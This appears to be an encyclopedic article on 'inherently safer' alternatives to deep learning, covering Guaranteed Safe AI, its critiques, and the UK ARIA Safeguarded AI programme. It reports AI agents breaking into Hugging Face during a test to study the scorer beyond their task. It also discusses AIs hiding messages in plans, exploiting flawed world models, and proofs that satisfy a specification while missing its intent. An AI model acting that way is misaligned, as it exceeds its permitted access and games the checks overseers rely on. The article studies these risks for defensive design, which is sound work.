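# Inherently safer alternatives to current deep learning

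## What "inherently safer" means and why deep learning is faulted

Inherently safer AI is a loose family of proposals for designing artificial intelligence so that certain dangers are never built in. Today's leading systems are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples, whereas older software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers mostly make these systems safer by adding safeguards, such as training the network to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, describes this layering as the strategy that developers are adopting. It reports that every current layer has flaws, but that several together protect much better than one.

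Some researchers want to design AI systems to be safer from the start, while others think developers can repair ordinary models well enough. The first group would build networks that people can interpret, let a system act only after a check has shown the action to be acceptable, or train a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. The term "inherently safer" comes from chemical engineering, where it has a narrower meaning than "very safe".

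### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Trevor Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, set out the idea in a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Three years earlier, a cloud of vapour had exploded at Flixborough in England after a leak from a plant that oxidised a liquid called cyclohexane. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that only a little of the raw material in such plants reacted on each pass. The rest was sent round again, so the pipes and vessels were full of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. The usual procedure was to identify hazards like this one and then add protective equipment, but Kletz asked whether the plant had to contain so much of the liquid.

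Ten years after Flixborough, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a plant at Bhopal in India. The plant made the substance only as a step toward another product. Storing it was convenient but unnecessary, and the tank held about a hundred tons. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used up the substance as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

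In *Inherently Safer Design*, an AIChE overview for American chemical engineers, Hendershot (2012) sorts safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural. For fire, a water spray is an active measure because somebody or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Insulation is passive because it works without anyone starting it, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A fire drill is procedural and depends on people. Using a material that does not burn is an inherent measure because it removes the fire hazard. Inherent safety means taking a hazard out of the design rather than adding devices to contain it.

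Kletz wrote that inherently safer designs "are not a recipe for absolute and complete safety". Hendershot adds that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that a change which removes one hazard may introduce another. Sometimes a hazard cannot be removed because the property that makes a material dangerous also makes it useful, as with gasoline's flammability. Strong coding ability in AI presents a similar hazard, and making a network readable would not remove it. Bengio and colleagues note that this ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and also useful for attacking computers.

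Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the vocabulary of safety engineering to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Later that year, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) illustrated inherently safe design with an airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen, which needs no equipment to prevent a hydrogen fire. In machine learning, the hazard they wanted to exclude was a pattern in the training data that does not hold in the world, or that leads to harm when a model relies on it. They proposed that developers either require models that people can interpret, so that someone can find and remove a bad pattern, or use only inputs that are causally connected to the outcome. They conceded that either approach might reduce the model's accuracy by the standard measures.

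### The standard recipe

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls the way developers make leading AI models the "standard recipe". It starts with an untrained neural network, which consists of many small processing units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. Numbers that encode a picture or a piece of text enter at the first layer. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, combines the results and passes them on, and the last layer gives the answer. In an image network, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most leading general-purpose models use a kind of network called the transformer, which has a mechanism called "attention"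 for picking out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that are key to a sentence's meaning.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the answers. The developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an answer is, and a computer looks for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. In symbols, it minimises

R = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

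where m is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, h is the network and L is the loss. For a language model xᵢ is a stretch of text and yᵢ is the word that comes next. If the network gave that word a low probability, the loss is high, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. Then it takes more text and does the same again.

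Doing this at enormous scale is called pretraining. The network is trained on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world and mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that receive scores, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of the answers. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have gone through all of these stages.

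People choose the network's layout, the data, the loss and the scoring. Nobody writes the weights. The critics' complaints all begin there.

### Three faults

Developers can look at every weight in a large model, but they cannot work out what the model computes by reading billions of numbers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says it is easy to see that a network extracts informative features from images, but difficult to determine how it defines those features or where they stop applying. Nobody can therefore check a large model for gaps and errors the way an engineer checks a drawing. The report's example is AlexNet, the image network whose success in 2012 helped make deep learning popular. AlexNet correctly classifies a photograph of a school bus, but classifies the bus as an ostrich after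 someone adds a faint pattern that the human eye does not notice. AlexNet is old and small, and later models are much better, but their inner workings "remain poorly understood", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The second complaint is that there is no precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers who write flight-control software begin with requirements and check the software against them. The National Academies observe that a learned component has only its training data as a specification. The usual example is pedestrian detection, which networks do rather well in some conditions. Yet *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the unambiguous definition of a pedestrian an open issue. It quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves unclear whether somebody on a scooter or a child in a pushchair counts. A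 car should avoid them both, so perhaps the requirement should say "person", but then somebody has to define what counts as a person in a grid of pixels. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised much the same question about a module that tells humans from other objects. A requirement for a general-purpose chatbot would be even harder to write, since it would have to cover whatever anyone might ask of it.

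A deep learning model's loss function is an average, so a rare and terrible error can be hidden among millions of good answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that it also usually measures the distance between a prediction and a label rather than injury or death. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, while standards for critical subsystems set targets for failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies judge that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

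Training can also instil goals that nobody chose. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that can act on a computer autonomously, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They had been assigned to exploit particular pieces of software, and nobody had asked them to study the scorer.

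Reinforcement learning may explain this behaviour. Training that rewards whatever satisfies a scorer may strengthen attention to scorers along with the skill that the developers wanted. This is an inference, since the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of the agents in the test had tasks that an unintended defect had made impossible, so their attention to the scorer may have come as much from having no way to complete the task as from any lasting goal. The case does show that highly capable models can adopt and pursue an aim that was not in their instructions. Goal-directed behaviour that a system has learned and its designers never specified is called implicit agency.

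These faults make each other worse. If people could read the weights, they could look for unwanted goals directly. If they had a precise specification, they could at least try to prove that no such goal would lead to a forbidden action.

### Proof, probability and reading

Formal verification is one of three ideas that recur in the proposed remedies. It means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case covered by a model of the system and its surroundings. For a car, a proof would cover every road in the model, not just the thousand roads used in a test, but it would not cover roads that the model leaves out.

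A Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities that results from updating prior beliefs on all the available data. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true: P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times in a row. The probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

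Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand what a model computes and why. Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain a model after ordinary training, whereas a model is interpretable by design if its developers built and trained it so that people can understand it without reverse-engineering. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count post-hoc interpretability as inherent safety, because an explanation constructed afterward is not the rule the model uses to make decisions.

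### Replacing the network, or keeping it and changing the rest

Researchers have tried to verify existing networks, and their methods work on small ones. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, finds that formal verification has serious trouble with scale and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these can seldom be expressed mathematically. The National Academies judge verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current image-recognition models. They think it is infeasible to scale existing methods up to provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers use to build most current AI products.

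So anyone who wants guarantees has to change something more basic. According to Dung and Mai, most approaches that aim at safety by design either use no neural networks or differ greatly from standard deep learning. The more radical option is to replace neural networks, as in the AXIOM system, which is built from objects, rules and probabilities.

Most proposals keep the neural network. Some change its architecture. Steerling-8B, a language model, answers through named concepts, and weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that a person may be able to trace them. Scientist AI changes the training. As Dung and Mai describe the long-term plan, its developers would train networks from scratch to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and the finished system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Guaranteed Safe AI changes the checks around the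 network, testing a proposed action against a model of the world before it goes ahead.

Kletz might have questioned that last one, since a checker around an unreadable network looks much like a valve on a tank that is still full. Hendershot thinks the label hardly matters in such borderline cases if the design is appropriate. It matters somewhat more for AI, because a reader who hears "safe by design" may assume the designers have removed the hazard when they have only contained it.

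Three questions therefore apply to every proposal. Which fault does it remove: unreadable weights, the missing specification, or goals that nobody chose? What has anyone demonstrated, rather than only argued on paper, and on how large a system? How much performance does it lose, or how much extra computing does it need, to get the safety property?

Whether a safer design is adopted depends largely on economics. In an extreme example from Dung and Mai, AI at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but "let's only build 2010-level AI" is not a safety plan because too many people would gain by ignoring it. Even a design that saves money can go unused. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating device for separating liquids that needed a much smaller stock of hazardous material and could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. It worked, but very few companies bought one, because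 distillation equipment was a small part of a plant's total cost and project engineers did not want to risk a delay over it.

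## Guaranteed Safe AI, which checks actions against a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI leaves the neural network unchanged and checks its actions mathematically before they take effect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper describes a family of approaches, each with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Each aims for a numerical guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout.

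The approach deals most directly with the lack of a specification. The network's weights stay unreadable, and it may still have goals that nobody chose, but the check should stop it from acting on such a goal whenever the action would break the specification.

### From a proposal to a certificate

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It takes the current situation and a proposed action or policy (a rule for choosing actions), and gives the range of possible consequences, with probabilities where known. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the model would contain the equations for the current in each line, the failure rates of the equipment and the likely demand. The model is separate from any representation of the world inside the neural network, so nobody has to extract one from the network's weights.

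The safety specification sorts those consequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One of Skalse's examples is "the AI will never tamper with this sensor". Scores in reinforcement learning, by contrast, reward an AI for getting as much of something as it can. A specification also usually needs the world model. For example, whether the command "open breaker 12" is safe depends on what else is happening on the grid at that moment.

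The verifier takes the AI's proposal, the world model and the specification, and looks for a proof that the proposal satisfies the specification in the model. If it finds one, it issues a proof certificate. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and a small program that people trust can do it. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would therefore have the AI find the proof. In his replies to a critic of the approach, he proposes that infrastructure should refuse any AI request that comes without a proof.

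In symbols, the verifier tries to show that

P(φ | π) ≥ 1 − ε for every P in 𝒫

where π is the AI's policy, φ is the statement that nothing unacceptable happens, ε is the risk that people have agreed to tolerate, and 𝒫 is the set of probability distributions that the world model leaves open.

Nora Ammann, also an author of the paper, describes further protection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two diverge, the system switches to a more cautious mode. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety. Before each step, the verifier looks at least two steps ahead. If the advanced controller is about to put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it, the backup takes over at the next step. The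 advanced controller then needs only short proofs. Long-term safety has to be proved for the backup, which engineers can keep simple enough to analyse.

Even if a plan is proven to keep the power on, an AI could hide a message in the plan's irrelevant details, perhaps for another AI to read. Ammann suggests also requiring proof that the plan is the only correct solution. A malicious AI could then only provide that solution or withhold it, which would convey at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have only one solution, so she also suggests a looser version that limits the AI's freedom to choose among correct solutions.

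### Why a single probability is not enough

Ammann wants a world model to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Under probabilistic uncertainty, the model gives the odds of each outcome. For example, a grid operator with decades of records can estimate the chance that a transformer fails in a given hour. Under non-determinism, several different sets of odds are possible and there is no basis for preferring one. An attack on the control room next month is an example, because the operator has no good estimate of how likely it is.

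Suppose the evidence about a grid controller shows only that its chance of causing a blackout in any hour, whatever has happened before, lies between 0.0001 and 0.0003. The specification limits the chance of a blackout over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to 5 percent. At the high end of the interval, the controller gets through one hour safely with probability 0.9997 and through all 1,000 hours with probability 0.9997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.74. The worst case is therefore

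1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1000 ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent. The verifier cannot issue the certificate. Even the low end of the interval gives 9.5 percent. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to bring the hourly probability below about 0.00005, a sixth of the present upper end.

Replacing the interval with an average can hide the worst case. If every rate between 0.0001 and 0.0003 is equally likely, the chance of a blackout is about 18 percent. The controller would then pass under a looser limit of 20 percent, even though the evidence doesn't rule out a 26 percent chance. The average is particularly misleading if an attacker has some influence over the rate, because the attacker will push it toward the high end.

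Suppose the engineers improve the controller, and their new evidence puts the hourly blackout rate at no more than 0.00005. The chance of a blackout over 1,000 hours is then at most 4.9 percent, and the verifier issues a certificate. Then a heatwave puts heavier loads on the lines than any in the engineers' data, and the true rate rises to 0.001. The chance of a blackout over 1,000 hours is now 63 percent. The proof contains no mistake, but the guarantee no longer holds because one of its premises, the limit on the hourly rate, is false.

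A runtime monitor might catch the problem, but it would have to watch something that changes before a blackout, such as the temperature of the lines. A monitor that counted blackouts would detect nothing until the first one, which would take 1,000 hours on average at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and by then it would be too late to prevent it.

### Stronger and weaker guarantees

A project can build each of the three parts more or less rigorously, and Ammann rejects the idea that the only choice is between absolute certainty and no guarantee. A rough scale looks like this:

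| Part | Absent | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Rules cover the AI's outputs only | A black-box network predicts the quantities that matter for safety | Experts can read and audit the model | A proof shows that the model leaves out nothing that physics permits |
| Safety specification | None | A learned score stands in for human judgement | Explicit rules cover a few named outcomes | A mathematical definition covers harm in general |
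| Verifier | None | Tests on a sample of cases | A proof that the chance of a violation is below a limit | A proof that no violation can occur in the model |

A proof of convergence falls between testing and a limit on the probability of failure. It shows that a system will come to satisfy its specification as it gets more data or computing time, but it may not limit the risk in the near term.

If the world model, specification or verifier is weak, strong ones do not make up for it. A flawless proof about a black-box world model is only as reliable as that model, and Skalse concedes that people might not trust such a model very much without some theoretical guarantee about how it learns. The grid certificate had a sound verifier and a clear specification, but it failed in the heatwave because of its world model.

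### Testing the system, or explaining it

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the main alternatives to their approach are inadequate. Developers currently look for examples of unsafe behaviour and patch them. Ammann objects that nobody can test every input or every situation in which people will use a system. She would require developers of sufficiently capable AI to demonstrate its safety to the standards applied to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

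In the grid example, engineers relying on tests alone would need about 60,000 hours without a blackout, or nearly seven years, to be 95 percent confident that the hourly rate is below 0.00005. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the controller will work. Omohundro accepts that statistics from testing are sound when they do, but he worries about attackers, who look for strange cases that no tester thought of, such as an input so long that it spills into a part of the computer's memory where it should not be.

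The figure of 0.00005 still has to come from data, even with a proof. But a proof lets engineers measure the parts of a system separately and calculate how they behave together. Omohundro describes mechanical engineering in a similar way. Its models combine physics with experiments, and the more physics the engineers understand, the fewer experiments they need.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a more sweeping argument against testing. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, nobody should trust it with the next pair of numbers, because any entry in the table might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because it follows a rule that can be proved to work for every pair. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, so its test results are no evidence of how it will handle other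 inputs. This goes too far, because networks regularly handle examples they have never seen, and good results on varied tests are evidence about similar cases. Those results don't guarantee that the network will handle every similar case correctly, and this weaker conclusion is enough for the argument.

A researcher using post-hoc interpretability may find a convincing explanation of how a network produces some behaviour and still be unable to bound how much the explanation misses. Even a complete account of the controller's calculations would not show what happens to the grid when the controller opens a breaker, because predicting that requires a model of the grid.

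Interpretability might still help to produce proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that converted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers into a Python program. His group then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact rule, and there may be no such rule for recognising a pedestrian.

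### How much of the world a model can cover

The most detailed criticism of the framework's world models is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson begins with a success for formal methods. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other 80 percent.

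Dickson expects the same problem wherever an AI acts on the physical world, and thinks it will be worse in biology. He argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Starting such a simulation would also require measurements that nobody has. A map of a millionth of a human brain, made by scientists at Google, took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

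Ammann replies that a safety guarantee needs a correct model but not an exact one. Suppose a model predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it does, the model is correct, and that bound may be all the specification needs. A model that includes everything that could happen, and perhaps some things that could not, is called a sound overapproximation. Engineers can make such a model less precise without making it unsafe, as long as each change widens the range of possibilities it includes.

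Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that a crude model can support a skill, but a guarantee would also need the error limit.

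Omohundro's better answer to the virus example is to avoid the prediction altogether. DNA synthesis machines could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has approved it, and Omohundro would use proofs to ensure that nobody can bypass the lock. Engineers know far more about locks than about the effects of an unfamiliar virus. But the proof now covers less, because a machine that satisfies it will still make a dangerous sequence if the body approves one by mistake.

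He also points out that people can learn what a system will do without simulating it. For example, the energy of an ideal weight bouncing on a spring stays constant, and that is enough to prove how far the weight can ever travel. Engineers used equations, tables of material strengths and design rules to build the roughly five million bridges that people rely on. A computer could check that an AI's bridge design follows those rules.

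Another participant in the same discussion replied that the rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that current engineering standards were probably not good enough against powerful adversaries, and said this was why he wanted stronger ones. An AI is a harder subject than a bridge because ordinary engineering models are accurate in ordinary conditions, but an AI that searches through millions of plans may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it. A sound overapproximation would rule out such plans, but it would have to be sound in every situation the AI could reach.

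A world model can also be too cautious. If it treats everything as possible, it is sound but blocks every action. In a debate with Skalse, one critic gave the example of an AI that writes software, some of which might exploit an undiscovered security flaw. If the world model cannot distinguish such code from harmless code, it has to block all the code. If it can, it must be nearly as intelligent as the AI it is supposed to check, and then someone has to explain why people should trust the model.

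Skalse answered that the model only has to predict what matters to the specification. Cryptographers prove things about a protocol without modelling the people who use it, and engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate. The critic did not dispute that some outputs can be checked this way, but existing tools already check them. The framework needs a valuable task that today's tools cannot verify but that a model much simpler than the AI could. Skalse suggested drug development, where a detailed computer model of the human body might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. No such model exists yet, though he thought AI tools might help create one before long. Much of the disagreement about the framework is about how many such tasks exist.

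The term "world model" has also become popular in a different sense. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the promise of current world models as giving an AI system an internal representation of the world. An AI can use such a representation to plan even if it is sometimes wrong, but developers would have to show how wrong it can be before a verifier could rely on it. Bengio's Scientist AI might supply models that include estimates of their own uncertainty.

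### Writing down harm

A perfect model of the world would still not show which outcomes are harmful. Dickson's example is a guarantee that a chatbot will never produce misinformation. A user might post an answer online, put it in a speech or send it to anyone, so it is unclear whose mind the model should cover. Misinformation is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can badly mislead people when it is attached to the wrong event.

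A reader of Dickson's essay found the same difficulty in software, which is a much more orderly setting. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of innocent requests to a database on someone else's computer and trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this will never happen, the programmer would need a description of everything the program could damage, including undiscovered bugs in other people's software.

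Worden argues that a guardrail must include a model of society and of what people believe and intend, because an AI has unforeseen effects on people as much as on objects. He would build this model from symbols or conventional software so that people can prove things about it. This makes the task even harder, since nobody has a theory of social life in that form.

Ammann proposes specifying which states of a particular system are off limits, rather than writing down human values. A separate requirement would describe the job. This gives the verifier what engineers call a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach the target without entering the forbidden region. For a power grid, the forbidden region could be voltages and frequencies outside the safe range. AI tools could search for surprising plans that satisfy the specification's wording but violate its purpose, and people would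 add rules to exclude them.

Such plans would be easy to find. A controller could keep the frequency steady, and so satisfy a rule about frequency, by repeatedly cutting off the same poor district. Somebody would have to notice and add a rule about who loses power. Ammann argues that people can at least read the rules and debate them. This is harder with a chatbot trained on a "constitution" of written principles, because nobody knows exactly how the principles affect its behaviour.

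Guaranteed Safe AI works best where the AI has little contact with people. It is much easier to apply to a robot that installs solar panels and speaks from a fixed script than to a chatbot. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology (a model that covers every way people could respond), or how to specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. The framework's practical solution is to keep very capable systems from talking to people directly and to use them on tasks whose outputs a verifier can check. That may be wise, but it excludes most current uses of language models.

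Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool called Hypothesis, attended the workshop where the paper was developed and turned down an offer to co-author it. In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about general-purpose AI when they argue that it is necessary. The complaint is a fair criticism of the literature as a whole, but less fair to Ammann, who does not present the approach as a solution to every risk from AI. However, Ammann's narrower claim makes the approach less of an alternative to current deep learning and more of a way to use deep learning systems for certain tasks.

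### The size of the proofs

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, like the National Academies, thinks that verification tools cannot handle whole language models, even small ones with a few billion weights. The tools also cannot treat the weights as exact numbers, because computers round them and the rounding sometimes causes errors. This is a strong objection to proving things about a whole network, but a weaker one to checking each plan as the network produces it, since the proof then concerns the plan.

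Plans and the model that the verifier checks them against can also be large. Chip designers have good reason to use proofs, because mistakes in finished chips are expensive and the designers work with exact ones and zeros. But a participant in the discussion with Omohundro reported that they can formally verify only small parts of a design. A model of a city or a human body would be much less exact than a model of a chip.

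There may be mathematical limits as well. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young claims a proof, in work still under way, that even simplified forms of a system's checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The result would concern the hardest cases. Omohundro's general reply to arguments of this type is that, although no program can decide whether every possible program will eventually stop, programmers need to verify only their own programs, which they can write so that a proof is easy to find.

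Proofs also become easier if they cover less time. Ammann suggests approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. At the original worst-case rate of 0.0003, the grid controller would meet the 5 percent limit for 170 hours, or just over a week. Weekly approval alone would not make it safer, because the worst case over six weeks would still be 26 percent. The benefit comes from what people do between approvals, such as inspecting equipment, updating the forecast and refusing to renew when the numbers get worse.

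AI may be able to write many of the proofs. In 2024 Omohundro expected systems to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and he hoped they would also translate engineering manuals into formal models. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with the proofs. His doubts were about obtaining the model and the measurements that go into it, so faster theorem proving does not address most of his objections. Better automatic translation of engineering knowledge would address more of them in fields that have manuals to translate.

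Once the proof is finished, a buyer can check a certificate for a machine's design, but Dickson asks how the buyer knows that the physical machine matches the design, down to its wiring. Someone using a chatbot on the internet cannot even look at the machine. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it, together with records of how each part was made, though somebody would still have to inspect the factory.

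Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole programme "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong. Ammann points to verified systems in aviation and on railways, but concedes that they are simpler than what the framework would need and take a great deal of labour to build. These systems show that proofs can be worth the effort when engineers understand the surroundings well. It is still unknown how much useful work a general-purpose AI could do if it had to stop whenever the verifier failed to find a proof, or how many experts it would take to write the world model. Finding out would require building the three parts around a capable AI and running it on a real task, which the UK research agency ARIA set out to do in its Safeguarded AI programme.

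## Safeguarded AI, the UK programme that turned to verified software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious, uncertain research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme to apply the paper's framework to real problems. By the spring of 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts and redirected another. Most of the remaining effort goes into software that comes with a mathematical proof.

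### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple originally wanted a "gatekeeper AI" to check that other AI systems would behave as intended in sensitive settings such as transport and energy. Bengio, who joined as scientific director in 2024, argued that advanced AI systems are so complex that people can only guard against them with AI. t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* reported that gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical at that point.

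ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a June 2025 call for proposals, describes the plan as a secure production facility. Frontier AI would stay locked inside and produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its intended task. A power grid operator might receive a controller and its proof certificate without interacting with the frontier model that made them.

ARIA split the work into three technical areas. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. One organisation would do the machine learning needed to make frontier models good at using those tools. Other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems.

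ARIA planned to give the machine-learning organisation £18 million and was unusually strict about who could receive it. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate British non-profit for it. The organisation needed a board whose sole mission was to ensure that its technology served humanity, and security good enough to prevent leaks of its models. It also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on how they would run the organisation. ARIA cared a great deal about who would control the resulting capabilities because it thought they would matter to the whole world if the research succeeded.

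Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. ARIA intended to narrow the applications to two to four areas in July 2026, and to have products or real pilots in those areas by the end of 2027.

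### The change of course

Applications for the £18 million closed on 1 October 2025. Eight weeks later, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why nobody would receive the money. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear in commercial models. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

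ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing projects finish as planned. It gives a further reason on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much less risky way of delivering AI than a chatbot that will attempt anything. The plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, a hypothesis ARIA says events have disproved. If anyone can rent a powerful model elsewhere, a facility that keeps one locked up protects only the people who choose to buy from it.

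Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in the spring of 2026, after almost three years in charge, and became a technical adviser. Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch.

The new director, Ammann, published a second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May. It repeats the point about the speed of progress and adds a political reason. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade people around the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely than it was in 2024. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, whoever builds it, and the £18 million has gone into the tools.

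ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper, and neither of its reasons shows that one would have failed. Faster progress made it wasteful to pay a special organisation for skills that would soon be on sale, but it should also make a gatekeeper easier to build. International agreement would have affected how many developers had to use one. ARIA's decision is therefore stronger evidence about the market and politics of AI than about the mathematics.

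### A program and its proof

AI can already write software much faster than people can check it. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that rewrote a 16,000-line collection of biology programs without help. A human engineer might have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Having someone read all 16,000 lines afterwards would use up much of the time saved.

Under ARIA's new plan, people write a specification in a formal language, usually with help from an AI. The AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If a step fails, the AI tries again.

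As in Guaranteed Safe AI, people need to trust the checker but not the AI that found the proof. The checker is also harder to cheat than an ordinary test, which a program can pass by recognising the test's inputs.

The weak point is now the specification. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. She requires the output to be in ascending order, with repeats allowed, and as long as the input. The AI supplies this Python function:

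```python
def sort(xs):
    return xs[:1] * len(xs)
```

It repeats the first number once for every number in the list, so given 3, 1, 2, it returns 3, 3, 3. The proof is easy because no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output has as many numbers as the input. The checker accepts the proof because it is valid, even though the function is useless to the programmer.

She could also require every number in the output to come from the input, but 3, 3, 3 still passes. If she then requires every number in the input to appear in the output, this function fails. Another function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3, which is in order, has the right length and contains the same two values. To rule that out, she has to require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

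Now only a correctly sorted list satisfies the specification. But the specification still covers just the returned list, so it does not limit how long the function takes or rule out sending a copy of the list to a third party.

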